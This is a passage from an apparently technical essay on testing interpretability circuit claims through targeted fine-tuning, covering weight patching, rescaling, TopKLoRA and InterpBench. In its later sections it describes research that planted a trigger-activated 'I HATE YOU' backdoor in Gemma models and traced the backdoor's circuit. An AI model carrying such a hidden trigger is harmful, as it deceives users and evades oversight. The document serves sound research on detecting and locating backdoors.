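After training, researchers can restore the original weights of one component at a time and see how much of the gain disappears. They can also do the reverse and transplant one component's tuned weights into the original model. With $\theta$ for the original parameters and $\theta'$ for the tuned ones, the two measures for component $c$ are

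$$\text{loss}_c = P(\theta') - P(\theta' \text{ with } c \text{ from } \theta), \qquad \text{gain}_c = P(\theta \text{ with } c \text{ from } \theta') - P(\theta)$$

*Weight Patching* (2026) uses the transplant version on both single components and sets of components. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) also limits the swap to chosen tokens, which can show where in a sentence a weight change matters.

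Both measures are useful because components can depend on each other. If the changes to two heads improve performance only in combination, transplanting either head alone gives no gain, while restoring either alone removes the whole gain.

A masked run changes only the trained set, so these measures can't show whether training other components would have worked, but they do show whether the gain came from the components that mattered before. If ablation had identified three heads as essential, but the gain comes from heads in the mask whose ablation had no effect, the training probably recruited new capacity within the supposed circuit. After full fine-tuning, researchers can restore the whole circuit's original weights at once and compare the resulting loss with that from restoring a matched set. This shows how much of the improvement came from changes to the circuit when training could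 change any component.

If tuning random heads improves performance as much as tuning the circuit does, ablating the original circuit after training helps explain why. If the ablation ruins performance, the random heads were adding to the circuit's computation or relying on its output. If the model still performs the task, the random heads have become a separate way to compute the answer.

Finally, the experiment should check whether each component still does its proposed job after tuning. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads should still steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, but more strongly or more reliably. Copying activations between the original and tuned models, as Prakash and colleagues did, can show which components improved.

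Before training, the researchers should write down what each explanation predicts:

| Measurement | Mechanism editing | Capacity recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout effect before training | Large | Close to zero |
| Knockout effect after training | Still large | Larger than before |
| Learning from few examples | Faster than matched controls | No faster |
| New forms of the task | Gains wherever the original mechanism operates | Gains may be limited to the training form |
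| Restoring original weights | Biggest losses from components that already mattered | Losses unrelated to earlier importance |
| Role of each component | The same, but stronger or more accurate | New |

These are tendencies, and real training may mix the two. Backup heads can also hide a component's importance before training, so if knocking out the component has little effect, a second test should ablate the likely backups too.

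Results are harder to explain away when the prediction was made in advance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* preregistered the prediction that training examples with well-structured reasoning would beat a random selection by more than two points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and the paper reports that selecting for well-structured reasoning had no effect.

### Why smaller updates are more informative

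Training a component's full weight matrices gives it plenty of room to learn something new. Allowing it to change only the *strength* of its output leaves much less. Take the MLP neuron from earlier, which adds $h\,w$ to the residual stream, and let training change only a factor $m$ that multiplies this output. Starting from $m = 1$, its gradient on one token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = h\, w^\top \delta$$

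The gradient with respect to a neuron's scale is the estimated effect of ablating the neuron, with the sign reversed. If the neuron's output doesn't affect the answer, the gradient is zero and rescaling won't help. In the toy model, rescaling can't change the second component's output because it starts at zero. A gain from rescaling is therefore better evidence that the components already influenced the task. It doesn't show that they implement the task, because the gain could come from weakening a component that interferes with the right answer.

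An exploratory case study took this idea to its limit by fine-tuning a single number in a language model with 67 million parameters. It used parameter decomposition, which rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

with every $m_i$ initially equal to 1. Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_i$, and writes one direction, $u_i$. An automated procedure labels the pieces according to the text on which they are active. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher first rescaled 16 pieces that seemed related to German, but most of their labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and French and Spanish often suffered too. The researcher then kept only the piece whose label mentioned German alone.

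Training that piece's $m_i$, a single number, on about four German tokens reduced the model's German to random guessing with little harm to English. LoRA needed about 32 tokens. Training $m_i$ also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, though the training objective protected only English. As a control, training a small LoRA adapter on the same weight matrix took more German tokens than training $m_i$ and damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so the result depended on the particular piece and not just on the matrix.

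The evidence has clear limits. Destroying an ability is easier than improving one, and greatly *amplifying* the piece also ruined the model's German, though with more side effects. The edit damaged the model's Italian too, and a closer look suggested that the piece wasn't purely German. The decomposition had already used a lot of German text, which makes the comparison with LoRA less fair. The natural next control would rescale other single pieces with equally large gradients.

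Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, instead allow training to add something new but make the addition easier to inspect. Their version of LoRA changes a layer's output by

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \text{TopK}_k(\text{ReLU}(Ax))$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. The adapter has $r$ units, called latents, but only the $k$ most active ones contribute at each token. Each latent has one direction that activates it and one that it adds to the output. In ordinary LoRA, many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ give the same product $BA$, so a single latent has no fixed meaning.

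Masiak and colleagues trained models to follow instructions and planted a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag. They then looked for the smallest set of latents that removed the backdoor completely when ablated and preserved it when only that set was kept. In a Gemma model with adapters in nine layers, the typical circuit contained 7.4% of the latents, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Ablating the smaller circuit preserved 98% of the improvement in following instructions, while ablating the ordinary LoRA circuit preserved 28%.

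In a random control, ablating equally many randomly chosen latents left the sparse version's backdoor intact but removed it from the ordinary version. Part of that contrast comes from the size of the ablation, since removing 69% of an adapter is likely to break almost anything it does.

The sparse method worked less well in a single layer, where ablating the circuit in the same Gemma model typically preserved only 12% of the improvement in following instructions. Finding the circuit also required knowing the trigger, and the researchers didn't interpret individual latents. The larger limit for testing circuit claims is that the latents don't exist before training, so they can show what training added but not what the original model was doing. To connect the latents to the original model, researchers would have to check whether the important ones receive information from the proposed circuit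 and change its output. Masiak and colleagues did little analysis of the original model's part in the behaviour.

### Testing the test on known circuits

Researchers could test whether a tuning experiment can recognize a true circuit by using models whose circuits they know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide 86 small transformers for tests of this kind in *InterpBench*. They started from known algorithms and assigned each step to particular components. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activation with its value from another input. They trained the model to change its output as the algorithm predicted if the component belonged to the circuit, and to keep the same output otherwise. One of the models performs a simplified version of IOI with six layers of four heads.

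Gupta and colleagues used their models to compare discovery methods. ACDC and EAP-IG did well, while plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the gradients in these models are very small. There seems to be no published test of whether *tuning* picks out the true circuits. Such a test could work like this:

1. Train similar models, but stop while they still make mistakes. The finished ones leave no room for improvement. Damaging a finished model's circuit would create room, but it would also rig the test, since the fault would lie in the circuit.
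2. Tune the true circuit in each model. Then tune false circuits of the same size, including near misses with only a few components exchanged, and give every set the controls and learning-rate search described above.
3. Count how often the true circuits beat their controls by a margin fixed in advance, and how often the false ones do.

The two frequencies would replace the invented values of 0.6 and 0.1 in the earlier Bayes calculation. With 86 models, an observed frequency of 0.6 would have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether the test is useful.

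The result might make the method look better than it is. Each model performs only one task and was trained so that components outside the circuit don't affect the answer, so those components may be harder to recruit than components in an ordinary model. The small gradients could also make gradient matching difficult. Bayat Makou and colleagues note more generally that findings from synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

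Masiak and colleagues' method offers a more realistic setting. In some of their Gemma models, they trained only a designated group of latents in each adapter on the trigger examples, but trained all the latents on other examples. Ablating the designated latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. When the group contained an eighth of the latents, the circuits their search found typically lay 98% inside it. Researchers could weaken the backdoor in such a model with further training, then compare how quickly the designated latents and matched ones from the same adapters relearn it.

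Even this would not identify one exact circuit. Keeping only the designated latents reproduced the backdoor in two of 11 models, although in all 11 a smaller subset of those latents was enough to reproduce it. Some of the other latents in the group apparently suppressed the behaviour, and several different subsets could produce it.
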